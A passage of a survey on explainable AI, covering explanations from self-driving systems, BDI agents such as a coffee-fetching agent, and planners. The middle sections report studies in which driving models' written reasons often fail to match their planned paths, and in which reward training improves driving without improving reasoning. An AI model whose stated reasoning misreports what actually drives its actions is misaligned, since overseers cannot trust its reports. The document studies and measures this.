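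The mood result has further problems. The paper reports F(1,60) = 5.90 with p < 0.001, but the correct p is about 0.018. It also describes the mood score as an average of three ratings out of ten, reversed so that higher scores mean a better mood. Yet the group it describes as least positive scored 15.57, and the group it describes as most positive scored 11.75. An average of ratings out of ten cannot exceed 10, and on a reversed scale the happier group should score higher. The researchers probably added up the three ratings and did not reverse them, which would explain both discrepancies and leave their interpretation intact. If they did reverse the scale, the combined message produced the best mood and there was no conflict between safety and comfort.

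Koo and colleagues also conclude that reasons lead to better driving, but their results support this only for drivers who hear the description too, because the reason alone did no better than silence. "Obstacle ahead" is also a warning, which would help a driver who had not seen the obstacle even in a car without automatic brakes. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of explaining the braking from the benefit of pointing out the danger.

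A later simulator study at the University of Michigan, which Newman reports in *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, varied the timing of explanations instead of their content. The car did nearly all the driving. Depending on the condition, it explained its plan before acting, explained afterwards, acted without explanation, or asked the driver's permission. Explanations increased trust only when they came before the action. None of the conditions changed anxiety or mental workload, so the study does not support the idea that explanations overload drivers. However, the Michigan drivers did not have to steer, so they had more attention to spare than Koo's students.

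Explanations given after the event may do little for a driver's trust, but accident investigators depend on them. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes a user study by Omeiza and colleagues of explanations with and without stated causes, and lists its audience as developers and regulators. An investigator often has a specific foil in mind, such as what a careful driver would have done, so contrastive explanations should suit this audience well.

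### Learning reasons from onlookers

Koo and colleagues wrote their messages for a car that reacted only to obstacles, but a car on a real road would need to give a suitable reason for every kind of manoeuvre. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) collected examples from which a program could learn to produce such reasons in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. Their dataset, Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X), has 6,984 videos of ordinary people's driving, about 77 hours in total, filmed from behind the windscreen.

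Online workers who knew US traffic rules watched the videos and imagined they were driving instructors. They typed what the driver was doing into one box and why into another. One worker wrote that the car was changing to the left lane and gave the reason that a school bus ahead was stopping. Each event therefore has both a what-explanation and a why-explanation. The reasons are more varied than the descriptions, with a vocabulary of 1,668 words for the training videos compared with 906.

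Kim and colleagues then trained a system with two parts. The *controller* predicts acceleration and changes of course from the video. It gives each region of the image a weight, and these weights form an *attention map* of the regions that could influence its output. The *explanation generator* writes a description and a reason. The researchers wanted the reasons to reflect what the controller had used, so they tried three arrangements:

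- *Shared map*: the generator uses the controller's attention map.
- *Matched maps*: the generator has its own map, but training penalises differences from the controller's.
- *Separate maps*: the generator has its own map, with no penalty.

With matched maps, the penalty is

λ Σₜ Σᵢ cₜᵢ (log cₜᵢ − log gₜᵢ),

where cₜᵢ and gₜᵢ are the weights that the controller and the generator give to region i at time t, and λ sets how much the penalty matters. It is zero when the two maps are identical. Kim and colleagues call the sentences produced with separate maps *rationalizations*, because nothing ties them to the image regions that the controller used. They call the others *introspective* explanations.

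Human judges then rated the sentences for 250 video clips. The table shows how often at least two of three judges considered a sentence correct.

| Arrangement | Correct descriptions | Correct reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Shared map | 90.8% | 62.4% |
| Matched maps | 93.5% | 66.0% |
| Separate maps | 92.8% | 64.0% |

The system described actions much better than it gave reasons. Connecting the generator to the controller made little difference. Matched maps beat separate maps by two percentage points on reasons, or five clips out of 250, and a shared map did slightly worse than separate ones.

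These figures also don't measure faithfulness. The judges compared each sentence with the video, so they could tell whether the traffic light was red but not whether the controller had responded to it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their training data has the same limitation. The workers guessed at human drivers' reasons, and nobody could supply the controller's true reasons for the program to learn from. The attention maps only partly solve this problem, because a region with a high weight does not necessarily affect the output.

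BDD-X has nevertheless become a benchmark for explainable driving, according to *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the language people use in such explanations. That study merges the two boxes into a single text, which removes the distinction between what and why. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) criticises BDD-X because much of it shows ordinary driving with nothing worth explaining. Its researchers chose videos of braking instead, and noticed that people agreed more readily about whether an explanation was needed in emergencies and near-crashes than in ordinary driving.

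### Explaining a car by its purpose

Most of the reasons given in this work are things on the road, such as a red light or a stopped bus. They answer "why?" in Dennett's sense of "how come?" People also explain a driver's behaviour by its purpose, which answers "what for?" In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) investigated which kind of explanation people prefer for cars.

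They showed 54 people short animations of traffic from above, drawn from a set of 14 scenes. In one scene, a car slows down at a corner where a building blocks its view, turns right and stops for pedestrians. Participants knew where the car was going and answered four prompts about it:

- *Description*: describe what the car did.
- *Purpose*: explain why it took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal".
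- *Mechanism*: explain how the scene influenced the car.
- *Counterfactual*: describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently.

Another 382 people rated the answers, except for the descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the corner scene, one person wrote that the car acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians", which scored 4.8. Another wrote that without pedestrians the car could have sped up immediately instead of stopping, which scored 4.33. Another answer to the purpose prompt, "It just followed the directions", scored only 2.06.

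On average, raters liked answers to the purpose and mechanism prompts about equally, and slightly preferred both to answers to the counterfactual prompt. Across all three prompts, the best predictor of a high rating was how much the raters thought an explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. People also mentioned purposes without being asked. About 38% of the plain descriptions contained phrases such as "waited to" or "in order to".

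Earlier experiments had favoured counterfactual explanations. Celar and Byrne, for example, showed people a program that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People were more satisfied when told that drinking three units would have left the person under the limit than when told that drinking five had put the person over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a single rule decides the alcohol case, whereas a car in traffic looks like an agent pursuing a goal, and people explain agents by their purposes.

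That may be right, but the experiment gave the counterfactual answers a disadvantage. Their writers had described how to change the car's behaviour, while the raters judged how well these answers explained why the car had behaved as it did, so even a good description of how to change the behaviour could get a low rating. Unlike the writers, the raters also did not know the car's destination, so an explanation that mentioned a goal could tell them something new.

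The results are not evidence against contrastive explanations either, because the purpose prompt asked for a contrast between the car's actions and other possible actions. Gyevnar and colleagues also point out that a counterfactual can express a purpose if it changes the car's action instead of the cause. For example, "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" shows what the stop was for, whereas "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" gives the cause of the stop.

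Half of the writers read that the car was self-driving, and the rest read only that it was a car. This had no detectable effect on how good their explanations were or how much purpose the raters saw in them. The result shows that people write similar explanations for both kinds of car. But the rating questions always called it a self-driving car, so people might judge explanations of a human driver differently.

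### Finding causes by simulating other traffic

The cars in these animations had no planning program whose real reasons anyone could check. For cars that do, Gyevnar (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems via Conversations and Explanations*, summarises a method that looks for the causes of a manoeuvre by experiment. Its name is CEMA, short for Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems. When someone asks about a manoeuvre, CEMA does three things:

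1. It returns the traffic scene to a moment before the manoeuvre.
2. It uses a model of how traffic develops to simulate many ways in which events could have continued.
3. It measures how closely each feature of the simulated scenes goes together with the manoeuvre, and ranks the features accordingly.

Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, and CEMA runs 100 simulations. The vehicle in front slows down in 50 of them. The car changes lanes in 45 of those but in only 5 of the others, so the correlation between the two events is 0.8. A truck in the opposite lane also speeds up in 50 of the simulations. The car changes lanes in 26 of those and in 24 of the others, so the correlation is 0.04. CEMA would cite the slowing vehicle and leave out the truck. Ranking causes by correlation follows a psychological theory by Quillien and Lucas, who propose that people choose which causes to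 mention by imagining alternatives in a similar way.

In tests on four complex driving scenes, CEMA identified the right causes even when many irrelevant vehicles were present. In a study with 200 people, participants rated its explanations at least as highly as explanations written by other people. The explanations also increased trust, which is only desirable if the car is reliable enough to justify it.

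This approach is more likely to give faithful explanations than learning from onlookers' captions, because it tests what changes the car's behaviour. But if the simulated car or traffic behaves differently from the real ones, CEMA may find a cause that matters only in the simulation.

*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a method for finding purposes instead of causes. Researchers first list the purposes that a car might have, such as letting a pedestrian cross. They then use recordings of the car's driving to estimate how often it takes each action in each situation and what happens next. The car's "intention" to achieve a purpose is the probability that it will do so from its current situation. Suppose the car brakes for a pedestrian in 90% of recorded cases, and braking lets the pedestrian cross in 95% of those. If braking is the only way to achieve the purpose, the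 intention is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The method can then explain a stop by citing a strong intention to let pedestrians cross.

A high value may reflect the car's choices, or it may mean that the outcome was likely whatever the car did. Montese is working on a way to tell these apart by comparing the observed value with the highest value the car could have reached if it had chosen every action to serve that purpose. The method can only find purposes that the researchers listed.

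### Driving models that write out their reasons

Kim and colleagues' system predicted the car's controls first and then generated a sentence about them. Many recent systems generate the text first. These *vision-language-action models* take in camera images and produce both text and a planned path for the car. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which its developers also tested on a vehicle, writes one sentence linking a decision to its cause, such as "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps", and then plans a path.

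NVIDIA opened a later model, Alpamayo 2 Super, to commercial use in August 2026. The model's outputs include chains of reasoning meant to help developers check its decisions, according to a Chinese trade report, 钛媒体's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*. In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) addressed how to run such models on a car's own computer.

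The written reasons can help people check decisions only if they are related to the path the car plans. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by adapting methods that researchers had used on language models. They kept the camera images the same, edited the text a model had written, and had the model plan a new path from the edited text. They deleted the reasoning in some edits and rewrote the decision in others, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" and having the text place the obstacle on the other side.

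Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning. The effect of an edit is

D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original),

where D is the average distance between corresponding points on two planned paths. For comparison, they blanked the cameras and measured how far that moved the path. They also checked whether the original, unedited path ended on the side that the text had stated. The percentages in this table give the effect of each edit relative to blanking the cameras. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of recorded driving scenes.

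| Model | Scenes | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Path ended on stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | DriveLM | 7% | −1% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

The driving models AutoVLA and ORION depended more on whether there was text than on what it meant. Deleting AutoVLA's reasoning moved its path more than twice as far as changing the stated decision did. Changing ORION's stated decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it, possibly because ORION's planner receives an internal signal from the language model instead of the words themselves.

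The meaning of the text mattered most in Alpamayo-1.5. Manalu and colleagues emphasise that even there it had less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and rewriting the decision still moved the end of the model's path about 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did, which could put a car in the wrong lane.

The last column of the table gives the results of a simpler test, whether the text correctly describes the planned manoeuvre. AutoVLA's text usually did, although rewriting it had little effect on the path, possibly because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction that could shape both. Both Alpamayo models ended up on the stated side about half the time, which is no better than chance. This measure may be too strict, because a car can nudge left around a truck and still end up further right if the road bends that way. Even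 so, a passenger who heard "nudge left" from one of these models would learn almost nothing about where the car would end up, so the sentence would fail even as a what-explanation.

In another experiment, the researchers digitally erased the object that a model had given as its reason, then ran the model again. The new text no longer mentioned the object, so the stated reasons depend on the scene. However, the planned path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its planned path stayed almost the same.

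*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that drive well also understand the causes at work in a scene. Its 7,285 questions included whether a car that drove through a green light would still have done so if the light had been red. Of the 13 models tested, ten were built for driving and three were general-purpose. The best model, a general-purpose one, answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%. Answers in an unreadable format counted as wrong, which may help explain a score below chance.

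Across the 13 models, the correlation between question scores and errors in planned paths was only −0.1. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a model that drives well may still answer what-if questions badly. Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning in a single scene and found that its path did not change. Manalu and colleagues tested hundreds of scenes, so their results are better evidence of how much the reasoning text affects the path.

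Training may help explain why a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match its planned path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared Alpamayo models before and after *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error to collect reward. In 200 samples, the planned paths often became closer to those of human drivers even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. If the reward depends mainly on the path, a model can improve its driving without improving its reasoning.

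Foutter and colleagues therefore added a reward for consistency. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to make five checks: whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. Training with this reward improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% over a method that rewards agreement between text and path, and by 18% over one that rewards accurate paths alone. In artificial scenes with rare events, the model trained this way was 1.6 times as responsive to changes as a leading existing model. They acknowledge that passing all five checks is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. A model could choose its path in some other way and still write reasons that fit it.

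*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) changes the examples from which a driving model learns. A rule-based planner chooses a path and records the rules it applied, the alternatives it considered and its safety checks. The researchers turn this record into text and train the model on the text and path together. This avoids the basic problem with BDD-X, whose reasons are onlookers' guesses. Here the reasons come from the program that chose the path, so they are faithful to the planner. However, the trained model is a different system and may learn to reproduce both the text and the path without using one to produce the other, so it would need the same editing tests as the other systems.

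## A coffee-fetching agent asked why it did one thing instead of another

A *BDI agent* is a program that chooses its actions from explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans it has adopted). It might store the belief that a colleague is out of the office and the goal of getting coffee. To explain an action, it can look up the beliefs and goals it used. This leaves less room for a mismatch between explanation and action than in a driving model, which can write a reason that has little to do with the path it plans. The hard part is choosing which beliefs and goals to mention, because even a simple errand involves many.

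*Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 62 papers from the previous decade on agents and robots that explain themselves. Nine used the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, more than any other named design. Thirty-nine drew on no theory of how people explain things, and about a third included no evaluation.

### Beliefs, desires and valuings

BDI researchers most often borrow the theory of the psychologist Bertram Malle, who studied how people explain behaviour in everyday life. People explain unintentional behaviour, such as tripping on a step, by its causes, but they explain intentional behaviour mainly by the person's *reasons*, meaning the considerations the person acted on.

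Knobe and Malle use the example of Jessie, who punished her son, to illustrate what counts as a reason. "Her son broke the window" gives her reason, because she could have had that thought when she decided to punish him. "She is a tyrant" may also be true and may help explain the punishment, but she would not have thought "I am a tyrant; therefore I should punish my son." Her character is part of the causal history of her reason. Traditional attribution theory in psychology misses this distinction because it divides explanations into those that cite the person and those that cite the situation. Malle, Knobe and Nelson test the traditional theory against the account based on reasons in six studies in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*.

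The same distinction applies to a BDI agent. "Ann was not in her office" can be one of its reasons, because the program checks that fact when it chooses an action. "A developer told it to save money" is part of the causal history, and the methods described below do not report it.

Malle recognises three kinds of reason. A *desire* is an outcome the agent wants, and a *belief* is something it takes to be true. A *valuing* is a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome, such as liking snow. Desires and beliefs correspond directly to parts of a BDI agent, and researchers can add valuings by giving the agent preferences among its options.

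Listeners learn different things from an agent's desires and its beliefs. *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024) summarises Malle's view that onlookers can often guess a desire from the action, since people in the same setting tend to want similar things. Beliefs are harder to guess, and citing one also makes the agent look more rational because it suggests that the agent considered its circumstances.

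Miller reports that Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued that because people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the terms they use to explain each other. In 2019, de Graaf and Malle published evidence that people already explain robots in those terms. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf cite this work and a similar study as showing that people do so spontaneously. Gyevnar and colleagues similarly found that people explained cars' behavior by its purpose, whether or not a human was driving.

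This evidence shows which words come naturally to people, but not whether those words fit the machine. Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of someone trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from one cup to another while the robot looked away. Nineteen per cent attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it, although robots arguably have beliefs only about their surroundings, not other minds. A robot that talks about its beliefs could reinforce such mistakes, or correct them by saying which beliefs it actually had.

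### Three ways to get coffee

*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, turns Malle's account into a method for generating explanations. Its example is Jo, an academic who needs coffee while visiting another university. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the same example for a software agent and extends the method to contrastive questions.

The agent has three options.

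| Option | Condition | Steps | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Get a staff card, go to the kitchen, get coffee | Poor but free |
| Ann's office | Ann is in her office | Go to the office, get a pod, get coffee | Decent and free |
| Shop | The agent has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee | Good but expensive |

The first step of the kitchen option involves a further choice, because the agent can fetch its own card or a colleague's.

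Winikoff represents all this as a *goal-plan tree*. The goal of getting coffee is at the top, the three options branch off below it, and the actions are at the ends of the branches. Some goals, such as the kitchen option, require the agent to do everything below them, and others require it to choose one branch. Each action can have *preconditions*, which must be true before the agent can perform it.

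To answer "Why did you do X?", the method goes through the tree and the record of what the agent did, and collects four sets of factors:

1. *Desires*: the goals above X in the tree. It leaves out goals that only offer a choice, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" tells the listener more than "I wanted coffee."
2. *Beliefs that made X possible*: the preconditions of X and of the actions before it, and the conditions attached to X and to the goals above it. It leaves out anything that an earlier step was bound to bring about, such as being at the shop before paying there.
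3. *Beliefs that ruled out alternatives*: at each choice above X, the conditions that failed for the other options.
4. *Valuings*: at each choice above X, a preference for the option taken over every other option that was available.

Suppose the agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card is also available and the agent has money, but Ann is out. The answer to "Why did you get your own card?" consists of six factors.

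| Factor | Kind | Why the method includes it |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | This goal is above the action |
| It had its own card | Belief | The action requires it |
| A staff card was available | Belief | The kitchen option requires it |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | This ruled out the office |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Both cards were available |
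| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | Both options were available |

The valuings are the least informative part of this answer. The method infers them from the choice itself, so "I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee" adds little to the fact that the agent went to the kitchen. In the earlier version by Winikoff and colleagues, developers label each option with its quality, cost and distance and rank these by importance, so the agent can explain that it accepted worse coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. Winikoff notes that developers could add the same labels to the new version.

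An inferred preference can also be unfaithful to how the program chose. A program that tries its options in a fixed order and takes the first that works doesn't compare them. Winikoff therefore treats ordered choices as a separate type and explains them by citing only the failed conditions of earlier options. A faithful explanation depends on the developer describing each choice correctly in the tree.

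### Which reasons people want to hear

An answer that lists six factors is long for a question about a staff card. One way to shorten it is to report only the kinds of reason that people find most useful. Maaike Harbers, who built agents that explained themselves in virtual training, used fixed patterns for this. One pattern gives the goal and the belief that made the action possible, as in "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room."

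Winikoff and colleagues compared that pattern with four others. They told 109 people about the coffee scenario and what Jo had done, then asked them to rank the five explanations. People preferred explanations that combined a valuing with beliefs and those that gave a specific valuing, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop." Harbers's pattern, which contains no valuing, and a list of beliefs alone both did worse. In two of the three groups, people liked the vague valuing "This is the best possible coffee available" least. That result counts against bare preferences like those in the six-factor answer.

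Participants in a second survey, about a software personal assistant, also favoured valuings. They preferred explanations that combined valuings, beliefs and desires, and the presence of a valuing best predicted a high ranking. They did not like explanations that linked one action to a later one, such as going to the kitchen to get coffee there.

Other researchers have compared goals with beliefs, but not valuings. In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) programmed a small humanoid robot as a BDI agent that helped people manage type 1 diabetes. Nineteen children and nineteen adults compared explanations that cited the robot's goal with ones that cited a belief. The adults preferred goal-based explanations more strongly than the children did. The sample is too small to establish a firm rule about age, but the result is a reason to test explanations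 on the intended users.

Kopecka and colleagues ran a much larger test with 468 people. Each person read about 28 actions by a household robot and rated how useful one explanation of each action was. Each explanation gave the robot's belief, its goal, or both, or only restated the action. For example, the belief given for preparing a meal was that it was close to a usual mealtime. People found explanations that gave both a belief and a goal most useful.

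The combination also contained the most information, but it had only two reasons, so this result doesn't show that more is always better. A BDI agent can easily produce six or more reasons. The contrastive method offers a different way to choose among them, based on what the listener wants to know about this particular action.

### What the foil removes

Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full answer. If someone asks why the agent did X instead of F, any goal above both X and F in the tree cannot explain the difference, so the method removes that goal and its conditions. But it keeps the factors about the choice at the lowest point where the two branches meet, because the agent chose X there.

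The method also removes the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff justifies this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, according to which people say what is relevant. Someone who asks about an action has presumably found nothing odd in what came before it.

For the question "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the branches meet at the goal of getting a staff card. The explanation omits everything above that point: the desire for kitchen coffee, the availability of a staff card, Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop. The remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and preferred using it.

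How much the filter removes depends heavily on the foil. Suppose the person asks instead why the agent got its card rather than going to the shop. These branches meet only at the top of the tree, and under Winikoff's rules all six factors remain, including Ann's absence, which has no bearing on the choice between the kitchen and the shop. Lipton's difference condition would exclude it, since Ann would also have been absent if the agent had gone to the shop. Winikoff's filter removes the factors that fact and foil share higher up the tree, but it keeps factors about other options at the point where the two branches split.

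People often leave the foil unstated. The method then finds every valid foil and keeps a factor if it belongs in the answer for at least one of them:

E(X, unstated foil) = ⋃ E(X, F), over all valid foils F.

A valid foil (F) is an action that the agent did not do but could have done instead of the action asked about (X). To test this without simulating every possible course of events, Winikoff requires that X and F could each have been the first action of different options at the same choice. For "Why did you get your own card?", the valid foils are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Explaining why the agent did not go to the shop already requires all six factors, so treating the question as contrastive does not shorten the explanation here unless the person names the foil or the agent can guess it.

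The test also rules out asking why the agent went to the kitchen instead of the shop, though an onlooker might well ask this. Going to the shop is not a valid foil because the agent had fetched its card and settled on the kitchen before it set off. Someone who sees the agent only when it sets off would need to ask about the card, which they may not know about.

Filtering can never lengthen an answer, so Winikoff measured how much it shortens one. A program generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes, shaped like a 22-node tree for making pancakes from earlier work by Joost Broekens, Harbers and colleagues. For every action and every valid foil, the program counted the factors in the full and contrastive answers. Once the full answer had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly constant, however long the full answer was. The reductions were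 also large for two trees that Winikoff did not generate, one for controlling lifts and one for planning deliveries.

This is good evidence that the method will handle larger programs. But the median counts all valid foils equally, and people do not choose foils at random. If they mostly ask about major alternatives, such as the shop instead of the kitchen, the typical saving will be smaller than the median.

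### Pancakes and a rescue drone

Shorter answers are not necessarily better, so Winikoff also tested them on people. Of the 161 people who responded, 30 were excluded for failing at least one attention check and another 27 for giving inconsistent answers about how much they trusted the systems. The remaining 104 read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. About a third received full explanations, about a third contrastive ones, and the rest none. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and said which they preferred.

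| What the system did | Contrastive answer | Added by the full answer | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | The ingredients were at home | It had not collected them or everything else it needed; its goals | Contrastive |
| Robot mixed the batter by hand | It had no mixer | Its goals | Contrastive |
| Robot flipped a pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | The first side was ready; its goals | Full |
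| Drone headed for a charging station | It was not at the station | Its battery was low; it had no new requests; its goal | Full |
| Drone gave supplies to a responder | It was with the responder and held undelivered supplies | Its battery was not low; it had no new requests; its goals | Not significant |
| Drone headed for the supply depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | The supplies were undelivered; its battery was not low; it had no new requests; its goals | Divided |

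Winikoff suggests that people preferred the full answer about the spatula because they didn't expect the foil the software used. The software had compared using the spatula with tossing the pancake in the air. Both require the first side to be ready, so the filter removed that fact. The filtered answer therefore omitted the one reason needed by anyone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake now instead of waiting.

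The same explanation fits the charging station example even better. The drone had agreed to guide a responder, so the obvious question is why it flew off to charge instead. But the software used charging the battery as the foil. The drone would fly to the station and charge there for the same reason, a low battery, so the filter removed that reason. The remaining explanation, that the drone was not yet at the station, was true but nearly useless, because dropping shared facts helps only when the foil is the alternative the listener has in mind.

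Contrastive answers nevertheless led to more trust than full ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive answers and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. A later passage in the paper gives the full-explanation medians as 3.17 for the robot and 3.0 for the drone, so one passage has apparently swapped them, but the contrastive medians are higher either way.

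The difference was clear for the robot (p = 0.009) but marginal for the drone (p = 0.042). In both delivery scenarios, the drone's full explanations mistakenly mentioned a task of guiding the responder, although its task was to deliver supplies. The contrastive explanations left this out, which may account for some of their advantage. Since both systems always acted sensibly, the study cannot show whether contrastive explanations would also help people distrust a system that acted badly.

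Other measures favoured contrastive answers less consistently. People who received them were more confident that the system had done the right thing in the first two scenarios, but not significantly so in the other four. They felt they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios. One significant result out of six could easily be due to chance, as with Koo and colleagues' six measures of driving. A feeling of understanding is also weaker evidence than a test result, and people did better on the fitness monitor's test of understanding with the fuller why-explanations than with the why-not ones. Winikoff reports that Omeiza and colleagues' driving study found no significant gain in understanding from contrastive answers, although the answers helped people assign accountability for collisions and near misses.

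The group that received no explanation had a median trust of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, slightly below the contrastive group and above the full-explanation group. Trust did not differ significantly between this group and either group that received explanations. With about 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it offers no good evidence that explaining these actions increased trust.

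In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who received full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. These were also the two scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation when they saw both. Asking users which explanation they prefer may therefore lead a designer to choose one that makes users doubt a correct decision.

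Winikoff speculates that explanations reduce confidence when they are too long or complex. In a later study of a health application for children with diabetes, Kaptein and colleagues had found that explanations made people less likely to follow the application's advice, and suggested that telling people what they already knew might put them off. Both ideas fit the pancake robot, whose full explanations included the goal of making pancakes. Neither study tested these ideas directly, and the p-values for the two scenarios (0.010 and 0.012) would not be significant after a strict correction for testing six scenarios.

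None of the study's twelve explanations contained a valuing, the most promising element in the earlier surveys. The contrastive ones also contained no goals, because fact and foil always shared them, so people were comparing a short list of beliefs with a longer list of beliefs and goals. An answer such as "I used my own card because borrowing one would have taken longer" would be contrastive and specific about what the agent valued. People might prefer it to any explanation in the study, but nobody has tested this yet.

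### Checking the alternative against a log

Winikoff's method reports which beliefs mattered but not when or how the agent acquired them. *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026) adds this information for agents written in AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language. An AgentSpeak plan has a trigger, a set of conditions and a list of steps. When something triggers several plans, the agent chooses one whose conditions it believes to be true. Ex-Plan combines these plans with a log of everything the agent believed and did.

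In their main example, a household robot's owner asks for a beer. The robot goes to the fridge and then orders more beer online. The owner asks why it ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge. Ex-Plan answers in four steps:

1. It finds the plan that produced the actual action. The order came from a plan for when the robot is at the fridge and the fridge has no beer.
2. It finds a plan that contains the foil. Taking a beer belongs to a plan for when the robot is at the fridge, is not already holding a beer, and the fridge has one.
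3. It lists the conditions that the second plan requires and the first does not.
4. For each of these, it searches the log backwards for the last event that made the condition false before the robot chose its plan.

If several plans contain the foil, the second step picks the one most similar to the actual plan. One measure of similarity divides the number of conditions the plans share by the number of distinct conditions across both, counting the trigger as a condition. The two beer plans share two of five distinct conditions, the trigger and the requirement to be at the fridge, so their similarity is 2/5.

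Davies and Esfandiari say that the third step leaves one condition: the fridge has beer. By their definition, it should also leave the condition that the robot is not already holding a beer. But that condition was true, so it could not have blocked the plan, and the fourth step finds nothing about it. For the fridge condition, the log shows that the robot stopped believing there was beer in the fridge when it got there and then chose the plan for ordering more.

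Winikoff's method would reduce the answer to "There was no beer in the fridge." An owner would probably be satisfied with that. A developer looking for a fault would also want the log entry, because it shows whether the robot discovered the empty fridge on arrival or had the wrong belief from the start.

Davies and Esfandiari tried Ex-Plan on two further programs. A cleaning robot skipped the dining room and went on to the kitchen, and Ex-Plan traced this to a report of heavy foot traffic in the dining room. A self-driving car turned left at a junction where it usually turned right. Turning right required the car to have chosen a route that went right, and the log recorded it dropping that choice. This hardly explains the turn, since it only means that the car did not turn right because it had decided not to. The useful reason is a traffic warning earlier in the log, but Ex-Plan can find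 it only if the log records enough about how one event led to another.

These three examples show that the method works on small programs with known answers. Davies and Esfandiari did not test whether people found the explanations helpful. The user also has to name the foil, and the method can miss beliefs that the agent infers from rules, because the log may not record them.

Ex-Plan also has trouble explaining choices based on preference, because it looks for whatever prevented the foil, and sometimes nothing did. When the coffee agent fetched its own card, a colleague's card was also available, so Ex-Plan would find no blocked condition. Winikoff's method would at least give the agent's preference for its own card as the reason. Ex-Plan could explain such a choice only if the log recorded why the agent selected one workable plan over another.

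## A planner asked why it did not follow the user's plan

A feasible alternative may still have taken longer or cost more. An *automated planner* can check this by working out the alternative in full and comparing it with the plan it proposed.

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that completes a task. It works from a *model* of the task, which has four parts:

- the *initial state*: the facts that hold at the start;
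- the *actions*: each has preconditions and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false;
- the *goal*: the facts that must hold at the end;
- the *cost*: a measure for comparing plans, such as the total time.

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when that action is executed and the goal holds at the end. It is optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost. Finding an optimal plan can take too long, so many planners return the best plan they have found when time runs out.

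### Two robots in a warehouse

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. Tom starts at shelf 5 and Jerry at shelf 3. They have to move pallet 1 from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot can unload a pallet only onto a shelf that a robot has set up, and it cannot set up a shelf while carrying a pallet. Two robots cannot be at the same shelf at once.

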